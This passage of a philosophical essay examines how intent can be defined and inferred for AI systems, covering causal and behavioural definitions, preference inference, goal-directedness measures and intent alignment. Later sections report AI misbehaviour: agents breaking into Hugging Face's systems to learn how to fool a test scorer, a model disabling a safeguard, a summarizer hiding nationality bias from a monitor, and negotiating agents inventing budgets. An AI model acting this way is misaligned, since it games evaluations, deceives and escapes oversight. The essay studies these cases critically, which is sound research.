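Two further definitions build on direct intent. An agent intends, as a means, any result of its actions that is necessary for something it directly intends. It *obliquely* intends a side effect if that effect is almost certain to follow from its action, or to follow if it achieves its aim. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths aren't an almost certain result of planting the bomb, but they are almost certain if his plan works, so he obliquely intends them. The definition uses the agent's own estimates of these chances, so he still intends the deaths obliquely if the police have sold him a fake bomb that cannot explode.

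Bob obliquely intends the destruction of Alice's car. This doesn't conflict with the calculation, because oblique intent doesn't require aiming at the result. It is roughly what the Model Penal Code calls acting knowingly. Ashton points out that a court can establish it without identifying the agent's aim, which may be easier when the agent is a program. The court still has to find that the agent was aiming at something and regarded the side effect as almost certain.

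### A version without beliefs and desires

To use Ward and colleagues' main definition, which they call subjective intention, we need to know Bob's utility and what he thinks causes what. Their behavioural version requires neither. We guarantee an outcome in the real world, watch whether the agent changes its policy, and count the outcome as intended if it does. If Bob learns that the insurer will pay him anyway and puts the matches away, he intended to get the payment. If he learns that a falling tree is about to crush Alice's car and still lights the fire, he didn't intend to destroy the car.

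They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must choose a policy that maximizes its expected utility, whatever we change, and it must choose its actual policy over an alternative only if that policy is strictly better. To see why we need the second condition, suppose that starting a fire takes no effort. With the payment guaranteed, burning the garage and leaving it alone are both worth 10. Under the subjective definition, Bob intends to get the payment, since not burning is now at least as good. But he might light the fire anyway, and then his behaviour wouldn't show his intent. The second condition excludes this by making him leave the garage alone in a tie.

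An agent that doesn't meet these conditions can still have an intent under the behavioural version, which applies very widely. For example, a thermostat would intend to warm the room if it leaves the heating off when the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a wide range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. This reintroduces the utility, because a rational agent in their sense maximizes it.

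*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their definition and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That description fits the behavioural version but not the subjective one, and the paper's own paraphrase depends on whether another policy would become "equally preferable to the agent". The paper then judges intent by a system's design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. An architecture usually has such a reason because somebody built it for one, so on that reading the test identifies the designers' intent.

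### Coins, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues tested the behavioural version on two kinds of AI system. The first was a set of game-playing agents that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. One agent was trained on the ordinary game, where the coin is always at the far right. It learned to run to the right-hand end and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Even with the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed course to collect them. It did intend to get the coin, because it gave up running to the end when the coin was right in front of it.

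The result is useful because both agents would have appeared to pursue coins equally in the ordinary game. But Ward and colleagues say they couldn't test every combination of outcomes, so they showed only that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the right.

They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the replies. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. So, by the definition, the model had intended its first reply to get him medical help.

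In another test, the researchers instructed the model to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if he suggested a banana himself but continued if he suggested an apple. In a third version, the researchers told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model first steered him towards "monkey" and, once he had said it, towards "banana", so it intended the first word as a means to the second.

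The definition did less well on the last test. A user asked the model to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing that he knew changed the model's behaviour, so the definition implies that the model had translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. In that case it didn't intend to teach him, much as the nephew didn't intend to kill the pedestrian he failed to recognize. Or the model may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Then, they think, it may have intended to teach him.

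The second explanation seems hasty, because a translator who knows what she is translating may only want to be helpful, and the reader's knowledge may be a side effect that she foresees. More importantly, both explanations describe what the model believed or was trying to do. The behavioural definition was supposed to make questions about beliefs and aims unnecessary, but only those questions help when its answer looks wrong.

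The demonstrations also cover only a handful of short conversations, and the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a reply had changed in a way that mattered. They say it is unclear how far a language model meets the assumption that it uses a causal model of its surroundings in a robustly optimal way.

### Learners that predict nothing

Ashton's list requires an agent to predict the results of its actions with its own causal model. Many reinforcement-learning systems can't do this. DQN, which plays Atari games, is called "model-free" because it learns how much reward each action tends to bring without learning what the action will do.

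Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can still have intent. They use a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. They argue that a learner rewarded for a result can be said to want it. Training makes the learner more likely to choose actions that led to the result, and this could count as believing that those actions work and acting on that belief.

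We can check this against the game in which picking up a key scores nothing and opening a door with it scores 10. After enough games, DQN's estimate for opening the door is close to 10, and for picking up the key it is close to 0.9 × 10 = 9. DQN picks up the key because 9 is higher than the estimates for its other moves. The reward may well count as a desire. But the 9 represents only the reward expected to follow, and would be the same if the key led to a treasure chest worth 10. Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be stretching "belief" too far.

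They also consider a second test of Duff's, under which a person intends the effects whose absence would make her action a failure in her own eyes. A learner doesn't judge its actions this way, but it does estimate reward. If the door opens and no points follow, the reward is 10 lower than the estimate, and a training algorithm would compute an error of −10. If a light over the door usually flashes but doesn't this time, and the points arrive as usual, there is no error. The error can therefore distinguish the system's aim from effects that usually accompany it. This idea is more promising than the stretched notion of belief, but the error is still a quantity inside a particular learner, and it measures how far the outcome fell short of what that learner expected.

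Ashton and Franklin also compare these systems to people acting out of habit. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term "System 1" for fast, effortless thinking, although they warn that psychologists dispute whether the mind has two systems. People do many things intentionally without deliberating, as Davidson said. But the philosopher Markus Schlosser, whom Ashton and Franklin rely on for this point, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person has at some time consciously formed an intention that bears on it. DQN has never consciously formed an intention, so the comparison supports their argument less than they suggest.

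Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. This resembles Butlin's view that a system's goals depend on how it learned. It also implies that an engineer who had a finished program but no record of its training could inspect every number in it and still be unable to say what it intended. This is odd because they describe legal intent as a mental state of the actor.

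### Values, models and decisions

Except for the behavioural version, every definition that gives a sensible answer for Bob represents both what he wants and how he thinks the world works. The behavioural version mentions neither, but the proof that it matches the subjective version assumes an agent that maximizes its expected utility. Neutral-looking symbols can make mental terms easy to miss. *Towards Responsible AI* defines intention for agents in a Markov decision process, a model made up of situations, the actions available in each, and the chances of getting from one situation to another. The paper says that it doesn't model beliefs or states of mind, but in the same passage it calls the decision process "a model of the agent's knowledge".

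The definitions don't require Bob to be conscious, have feelings about insurance, have a brain or be human. We could replace him with a company or a program and do the same arithmetic. A precise account of intent therefore doesn't have to describe what intending is like from the inside. But a functionalist would still count a utility and a causal model as psychological states, and most of the definitions need them. Without the utility, we can't distinguish the greedy Bob from the vengeful one. Without the agent's own model, the man with the fake bomb counts as having intended only to leave a harmless parcel on a plane.

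The best objection is that a utility needn't be a state of the agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey a few consistency rules, we can always find numbers that represent them. On this view, saying that the payment is worth 10 to Bob and the car is worth nothing is only a short way to describe what he would choose.

It is disputed whether conduct can fix the numbers. Even if it can, the record would cover mostly choices that Bob never has to make, such as what he would do if lightning were about to strike or if Alice had already sold her car. These are facts about how Bob in particular is disposed to act, and another man beside him with the same box of matches may be disposed differently. So the objection turns Bob's desires into dispositions to choose, as behaviourists have long wanted to, but it still has to refer to him to define his intent.

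The causal definitions also rely on a third mental notion, that of a decision. The climber whose hands loosen on the rope wants to be rid of the other man, and his model of the situation is accurate. If we treat the loosening as his decision, the definitions imply that he intended the man to fall, because he would have had no reason to let go if the weight and the danger were going to disappear anyway. To get the right answer, we have to treat the loosening as something that happened to him. We can't use the definitions to choose between these two treatments, because they apply only after somebody has marked which of the climber's movements he chose.

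## Whether behaviour can settle what a system intends

If we are to define intent without looking inside anyone's mind, behaviour has to determine it. But even a complete record of a woman's behaviour, showing which of her movements she chose and what she would choose in every situation she could face, wouldn't be enough to work out what she wants.

### One policy and three planners

A woman passes a bakery on her way to work from Monday to Saturday, but buys a cake only on Saturday. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide any explanation of such behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants to take it. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which sets out how she acts in every situation. Her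 good sense, biases and mistakes all belong to the planner.

Let R be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternative, and let −R be its negative:

| | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday, walks past | 1 | −1 |
| Weekday, buys a cake | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday, walks past | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday, buys a cake | 1 | −1 |

At least three explanations fit her conduct exactly:

- She has reward function R and a rational planner, which always picks the action with the highest reward.
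- She has reward function −R and a perverse planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She has a planner that ignores rewards and produces this policy whatever she wants.

She gets what she wants every day on the first explanation, and what she hates on the second. The third is compatible with any reward function, including one in which cake disgusts her. Armstrong and Mindermann studied machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. Whatever such a machine does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

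Watching the person for longer wouldn't settle what she intends, because we have assumed that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than two familiar ones. We can't tell from someone's choices whether all her rewards are twice as large as we think, but doubling them wouldn't change her preferences. And if a perfectly rational agent's choices in one setting fit several reward functions, we can narrow them down by watching it in other settings.

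The same problem affects the behavioural test of Bob's intent. A perverse Bob, who hates money, enjoys effort and always does what he likes least, would also put the matches away if he learned that the insurer would pay anyway.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perverse explanation, which nobody would take seriously, is hardly more complicated than the sensible one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a sensible explanation into its perverse opposite takes only two minus signs, one in front of the planner and one in front of the reward function, which add almost nothing to the length.

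The explanation on which she ignores rewards does even better. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit her conduct can work out her policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy. Adding "do this, whatever the rewards" to that description takes only a few more symbols.

By contrast, the explanation we would accept is probably longer. If the woman is trying to lose weight but gives in on Saturdays, the planner has to contain facts about how tempting cake is and when her resolve fails. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

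This last step is less secure than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it mostly with informal arguments. All their results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language so that the right explanation was a single 0. But the point about minus signs requires only a language in which a minus sign is easy to write.

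To choose among the explanations, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. If we assume, for example, that people usually do what they expect will get them what they want, we can rule out the perverse planner. People often agree about one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions of this kind, which observation alone couldn't have supplied. But in one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also apply such assumptions to things that have no motives. Freire and colleagues cite a classic animation of moving triangles and circles in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape.

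A functionalist can reply that the assumption about getting what one wants is part of what "want" means. If a state always drives the woman away from cake, it isn't a desire for cake. This seems a good answer to the perverse planner, but it leaves two sensible explanations of her Saturdays. She may intend to have one cake a week as a treat, or intend to have none and fail. We could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour, and to use it we have to assume something about how far people mean what they say about their diets.

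### Measuring goal-directedness

AI researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random.

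Rajcic and Søgaard raise several difficulties. Without the cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching hard gets the same score as one strolling about. If one of two mice in the maze turns away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be trying to mislead the other. To find out, we would have to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

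Another difficulty is deciding how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any piece, or anything that stops it being hungry. We can swap the cheese for a different piece, or for an olive, and see what the mouse does. But we can always add another detail to the description, and no experiment tests them all.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Their examples don't fully support this conclusion. Once we have fixed the maze and the goal, it is a matter of fact whether supposing that the mouse has that goal predicts what it does. But somebody has to propose the goal first, and several proposed goals may predict the mouse's behaviour equally well.

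A system may also fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. A mouse with a blocked nose may want the cheese and still wander. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a model's relevant abilities separately, then compares what the model achieves with what those abilities would allow. Roughly, a model that could finish a job 80% of the time but finishes it 40% of the time is using half its ability. This separates not trying from not being able to. But the researchers give the model its goal, so the score can't be used to identify which goal a system has when nobody has given it one.

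### A map inside a language model

A wrong move may come from a false belief rather than the lack of an aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and showed it the whole grid, including the walls.

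The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. In one version, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the instruction to reach the goal may have competed with an association from training, because keys usually help in games.

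Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to find out how the model represented the grid. The probe is a small neural network that guesses what is on each square from the model's internal activity. It got about 70% of the squares right, and on average it placed both the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. The researchers could then compare the model's moves with this decoded map. If the model steps right when the goal is on its left, it seems not to be heading for the goal, but the step makes sense if the decoded map shows the goal on the right.

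On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best ones on the decoded map. Of its moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches are probably luck, because the model has only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good.

The researchers also haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves. When they altered the activity in a single layer of the network, the moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at certain points in the text. The map may therefore exist without being the reason the model moves as it does. Similarly, the driver who stretched had a reason to signal but didn't raise his arm for that reason.

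Even if a map did guide the model, we would still need assumptions, because the map shows where the model takes the goal to be but not whether the model is trying to reach it. To work out which moves were right, Arghal and colleagues assumed that the model was trying to reach the goal, as they had told it to.

Internal evidence like this counts against a purely behavioural account of intent, because two systems could make the same moves when only one had a map. It fits functionalism well, since the researchers identify the map by what it tracks and how it relates to the moves, not by how anything feels. It gives less support to the view that a mental state needs more than the right functional role. Searle could point out that the researchers supplied the labels "wall" and "goal" when they trained the probe, and that the map is about walls only for them.

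### Bluffs and reflexes

A probe for a hidden aim is much harder to check than a probe for walls, because everyone can see where the walls are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses devices that would warn us when an AI system is trying to deceive someone. To test such a device, we need examples we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But deception in this sense means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so we can't label the examples without deciding what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve.

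Deception can work in different ways. A stick insect can't help looking like a twig. A dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. To find out whether the dog is more like the insect or the player, we can see what it does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it goes on whining in the same way, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

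AI systems produce many cases like the dog's. In one study, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and rewarded it when another copy of the model, relying on the summaries, favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more harshly, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say this would need to be investigated.

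Role-play also makes the labels doubtful. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scene that calls for deception, and it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or only playing a part. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a statement may be honest even if it contradicts the model's earlier answers.

Smith and colleagues still think that carefully varying a model's situation can help, as it does with the dog. They say that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that at worst there may be no determinate answer. If there is none, a better detector wouldn't help, because there would be no fact for it to detect.

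*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes a related criticism of studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking over and over for an orange.

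Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming rely too much on striking anecdotes, often omit control conditions, and use words like "intend" and "know" without enough support. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The model then found that its developers wanted something different, and it sometimes disabled a safeguard to pursue its goal. It may have been scheming, but a more mundane explanation is that it was following its instructions. Running the experiment without the emphatic instruction would help us choose between these explanations.

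They want better experiments because they take the risk of AI scheming seriously, and they don't claim that AI systems can't scheme. Their advice allows mental words where the evidence supports them. When we say that a system deceives, we claim something about what it would do if its audience believed something else, and we can often test that claim.

### Persistence and bargaining

Gervais and Nay start from the law, where courts infer a person's purpose partly from her persistence and how she adapts to obstacles. They ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave the same way.

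In the first, they told an agent to build a server (a program that answers requests from other programs) that checks who is asking. They then put obstacles in the agent's way, such as missing software, refused permissions and a configuration file that became corrupted halfway through. They ran 50 trials, randomly varying the order and severity of the obstacles.

The agent hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, and sometimes switched to a different programming language. It did best when all four kinds of obstacle occurred together, apparently because small repairs would not work and it had to start over. In some trials that counted as failures, it had written complete code but the obstacles prevented it from running that code. It sometimes gave up, but it did not swap the task for an easier one in any of the 50 trials.

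This is good evidence that the agent kept to its task, though 50 trials can't exclude occasional lapses. If the agent changed its goal in an average of one trial in 25, the chance of seeing no change in 50 trials would still be about one in eight. Gervais and Nay had also given the agent its goal, so someone who thinks machines have only borrowed aims can accept the whole result and say the agent was persistently pursuing their goal, not one of its own.

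In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. The buyer had to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, while the seller had to maximize revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a model contract or advice on tactics. Every session ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the rounds allowed, and the contracts contained terms that weren't in the instructions. The agents also misled each other by opening with extreme prices and citing budget limits and costs that didn't exist.

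Gervais and Nay treat the unbroken run of agreements as a sign of structured, strategic behaviour. But a buyer who cares only about cost and access should be willing to walk away from a bad enough offer, so agents that always agree may be aiming at agreement itself, or may just have a habit of agreeing. We could test this by offering the buyer terms that no sensible buyer would accept.

The invented budgets raise the same question as the dog at the door. People who haggle often say that they can't go above a certain price, and an agent trained on human writing may have picked up the habit. To test this, we could have the seller announce that it has seen the buyer's real budget. A buyer that was trying to create a false belief should then change what it says about its budget.

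Gervais and Nay say that their experiments cover only some kinds of autonomy, under controlled conditions, and don't show that the agents are conscious or morally responsible. They also report that Claude Code, an AI system, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results with little human guidance, which they present as a further illustration of how far machines can go without direction. Claude Code's role is also a reason for caution, since judging whether an agent has changed its goal requires the kind of interpretation that is in dispute.

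Their larger argument is that if persistence counts as evidence of purpose in people, courts can't simply ignore it in machines. That much is fair, but courts can infer so much from a person's persistence because they assume she wants roughly what other people want and is about as rational as they are. Nobody knows how many of these assumptions hold for an AI agent, and we can't infer the answer from its persistence.

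### A motive from the records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of studying the records on OpenAI's premises, concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. From the break-in alone, one could have guessed that they were looking for the answers.

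The records included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and label the reason or reasons each one gave. The AI systems gave 97 agents a label related to the scorer, and 89 a label related to solutions or records of earlier attempts. When they picked one main motive for each agent, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

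METR says that nobody checked these labels in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help them and were looking for anything useful. The percentages are therefore much less exact than they look.

The best support for METR's conclusion comes from what the agents believed. They had already found a way to work out the answers, and according to METR the scorer would have accepted them. From this alone, it is hard to see why they carried on. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Given that belief, it made sense to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and more answers would have been of little use. As with the model on the grid, the agents' beliefs explain conduct that would look pointless from the facts alone.

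An account of the agents' intent also needs to be careful about what they wanted to fool. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents put a lot of work into making cheating look legitimate to the scorer but seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. A charge that they "intended to deceive" would not distinguish deceiving the scorer from deceiving people.

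A chain of thought, however, does not always show what caused a model's behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but they mentioned relying on the hint only 20 to 30% of the time. Davidson allowed that people can be sincerely wrong about which desire moved them, and a model's account of its reasons may be wrong too. Smith and colleagues think that labels based on chains of thought are sound for the models of 2025 but may not be for later ones. In METR's case, the stated reasons at least fit what hundreds of agents did over several days. Unlike the model that researchers told to succeed at all costs, these agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

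### What would settle a disputed case

Suppose we still disagree about whether one of these agents wanted to fool the scorer or to find solutions.

Someone who locates purpose in behaviour would run the agent again in changed circumstances. For example, we could convince it that the scorer checks only the answer. If it then submitted the answer it had and stopped, that would be strong evidence that it was trying to satisfy the scorer. If it kept searching for solutions, we would have to reconsider that explanation. This is the most practical test, but to use it we must assume that the agent does what it expects to serve its goal.

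If purpose depends on selection, we need to look at the agent's training. Perhaps training rewarded models for satisfying automatic scorers, whether or not they did the task properly, and so they acquired the habit of studying scorers. That history would support saying that the habit is for satisfying scorers, even if this agent happened upon the attack for some other reason.

A functionalist would want to find states inside the agent that represent the scorer and guide its choices. Researchers would have to change these states and see the agent's conduct change accordingly, since the experiments on the grid show that decoding them isn't enough. Davidson would ask for the same causal link, and also for an argument that the states are beliefs and pro attitudes. For Anscombe, the natural evidence is the agent's answers to "Why?", provided they express its own understanding of what it is doing.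 A chain of thought looks like a list of such answers, but people disagree about whether it expresses any understanding.

A court could often decide the case without choosing between the motives. If it followed Ayres and Balkin, it would decide who has to pay by asking what was foreseeable and whether the people responsible had taken enough care. But if a law made liability depend on whether someone had meant to obtain confidential data, the court would still need either a rule for assigning that aim or evidence about somebody's state of mind.

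The scorer's code has an exact meaning, and anyone who has it can work out which answers would pass. The agent's program also has an exact meaning, which determines its output for any given input and run of random numbers. But, as with Euclid's program, we can't tell from that meaning which result is the aim. Someone who thinks that formal semantics codifies intent would therefore need a specification that people had adopted for the agent. She could then prove or test whether the agent met it, and if it didn't, she would call the attack a fault without looking for a motive.

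For Searle, none of this evidence would show that the agent itself wanted either thing, and he would have reached the same verdict before anyone read the transcripts. He could still use METR's findings to predict what such agents will do next and ask what the people at OpenAI had intended.

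## What this means for specifying AI goals

The people at OpenAI who set the cybersecurity test had aims, and perhaps the agents that took it did too. Whenever someone gives an AI system a goal, we can ask what that person wants and what the system, if it has aims, is trying to do. An account of intent may work well for one question and badly for the other.

Since 2018, AI safety researchers have used a definition of alignment that refers to both the system's aims and its operator's wishes. Under this definition, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Many now call this intent alignment, to distinguish it from giving a system good values of its own.

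Suppose a man sends an assistant to buy fruit. The assistant thinks he likes apples and buys some, but he prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned with him, because it was trying to get what he wanted. An assistant that bought oranges because the shop paid it a commission would not be aligned, even though he would be happier with the fruit. Under this definition, alignment depends on the assistant's motive, not its knowledge or skill. Supporters of the definition think a system that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

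Critics think this treats too many serious problems as mere lack of skill. A system that is trying to help people might give them persuasive but wrong moral arguments, or give them so much power so quickly that their values no longer give sensible answers. People might then want something only because the system changed them.

The definition is also imprecise about both "trying" and "wants", as its main proponent admits. A system isn't necessarily trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but most people don't spend their lives trying to have as many children as possible.

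The operator and the system needn't have the same goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions within certain rules. Similarly, a shopkeeper who wants to make a profit may want her cashier only to give the right change.

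### Smiley faces

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Intended goal*, gives an example of a written goal that departs from the intended one. A programmer wants an AI system to create worthwhile happiness and writes a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome. A universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces gets the highest score, so the system makes one. Yudkowsky calls worthwhile happiness the intended goal and locates it in the programmer's mind, possibly as an intuition she has never put into words.

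The system in this story does exactly what the formula requires. The programmer wrote the wrong formula, like a shopper who needs milk but writes "eggs" on the list. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin even though its training rewarded what the researchers wanted. A better formula would prevent the smiley faces, but it wouldn't have helped the agent, which needed more varied training levels.

If public rules determine intent, we don't have to consult the programmer's mind to recognize an obvious failure here, because everybody knows that a smiley face isn't happiness. It's harder to judge a system that gives everyone a harmless drug that keeps them content, because people disagree about whether that would be worthwhile happiness, and the programmer may never have thought about it.

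### "Optimize this processor"

A second example from the alignment debate is an everyday request that could go badly wrong. An engineer who designs chips for hearing aids gives an AI system her latest plans and writes "Optimize this processor." She wants the battery to last longer but doesn't say so. The system finds two alternatives to her design:

| Design | Million operations per second | Milliwatts | Billion operations per joule |
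|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Fast | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Frugal | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |

If her intent is a state of her mind, the system has to model her. It might choose the lower-power design because she has complained about batteries in her emails for a month. But it could easily be wrong. The complaints may have been about an earlier product. Or she may never have considered whether to give up a tenth of the speed to cut the power by three-quarters, in which case there is no preference for the system to find. It can ask her, but the way it asks may affect what she decides. Her colleagues also can't check its choice without asking her.

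The system might instead look for a pattern in the designs she has approved before. If she has always picked the design that uses the least power, the frugal design again looks right. But, as with the woman at the bakery, her choices have several possible explanations. She may have hated those designs and approved them only because her manager insisted.

If public rules determine what an instruction means, the system should do what a competent chip designer would take the instruction to mean. This excludes the outcome that worries safety researchers most, in which the system covers the Earth in processors, because nobody would understand the engineer's words that way. It helps less in choosing among the three designs, since designers of data-centre chips and hearing-aid chips mean different things by "optimize". It also gives the wrong result if the engineer wants something unusual, such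 as a fast version for one laboratory test. And because the shared rules developed among people with limited powers, there may be no convention about whether the instruction allows a system to spend the company's yearly computing budget overnight, which no human designer could do.

If the text codifies her intent, the system has to satisfy the text. Her three words don't rank the designs, so somebody has to replace them with a formula. "As many operations per second as possible" selects the fast design, which would drain the battery thirty times as quickly as her present design does. "As many operations per joule as possible" selects the frugal one. "As little power as possible, with at least ten million operations per second" selects the present design and leaves the system with nothing to do. Each formula is exact, and each could reasonably be called optimizing. Even the right formula can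 omit a requirement. If nobody wrote down that the error-detecting circuits had to stay, a design might score well because it leaves them out.

The accounts also differ in who can catch a mistake. If the standard is what the engineer has in mind, she may be the only person who can tell that the system chose badly. If the standard is a set of public rules, any competent designer can tell. If it is a formula, anyone who can do the arithmetic can check the design, but only against the formula. A sensible system would probably use all three. It would follow any formula she gave it, fill the gaps with what designers normally mean, and depart from that if it had good evidence that she wanted something else. It would also need a rule for cases where these conflict.

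### Is there one intent to follow?

In 2025, a sceptic argued that the idea of aligning an AI system with people's intent is incoherent, because neither people nor companies have a unified intent.

Ordinary instructions are ambiguous, so an AI system must use its own judgement or ask. The answers will be ambiguous too, so it still has to judge when to stop asking. Instructions also conflict, as when a developer wants code that is both very fast and easy to maintain. And if the developer asks for something whose consequences would horrify him, the system ought to refuse. In each case, the system needs to know what he would endorse if he thought about it, even though his wishes conflict and he doesn't fully understand them.

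When a company develops the system, someone must also decide which employees count as the developers and what happens when they disagree. If a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which the system gets its instructions, the system has to decide whether to obey him.

The sceptic concludes that the system will eventually resolve some conflict the wrong way, which could be disastrous if it is very powerful, unless it works out what people would want if they knew more and had resolved their conflicts. Researchers call this people's coherent extrapolated volition. In the sceptic's view, a system that works this out has gone far beyond following anyone's present intent.

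The main reply is partly a concession: people have few long-term intentions, so long-term intent alignment usually has nothing to match unless someone has formed a specific aim. But intent alignment can mean something narrower, that a system follows one person's short-term instructions as that person meant them. When a researcher says "Summarize this paper", he wants something fairly definite, even if he has mixed feelings about his career.

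The sceptic answers that the hijacked channel is still a problem. If a stranger types into the engineer's account and the system obeys, it is following the account rather than the engineer. If it refuses, it must be using something beyond her instructions to determine what she wants.

The reply seems right about coherence, because conflicting wishes don't rule out intent. On Bratman's account, we use intentions to settle such conflicts. The man who wants both to play basketball and to finish his paper can intend to finish the paper. A company can settle its members' disagreements with a procedure, although the discursive dilemma shows that the outcome may depend on which procedure it uses. A bank clerk can refuse a stranger's forged cheque without knowing what her customer deeply values, but she needs a rule about whose signature counts. An AI system also needs such a rule, and it can't be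 found in the engineer's mind.

But the sceptic's argument is still strong when tasks are long and open-ended. Nobody who tells a system to run a company well for ten years has a definite intent about most of the choices it will face.

### Checking with the user

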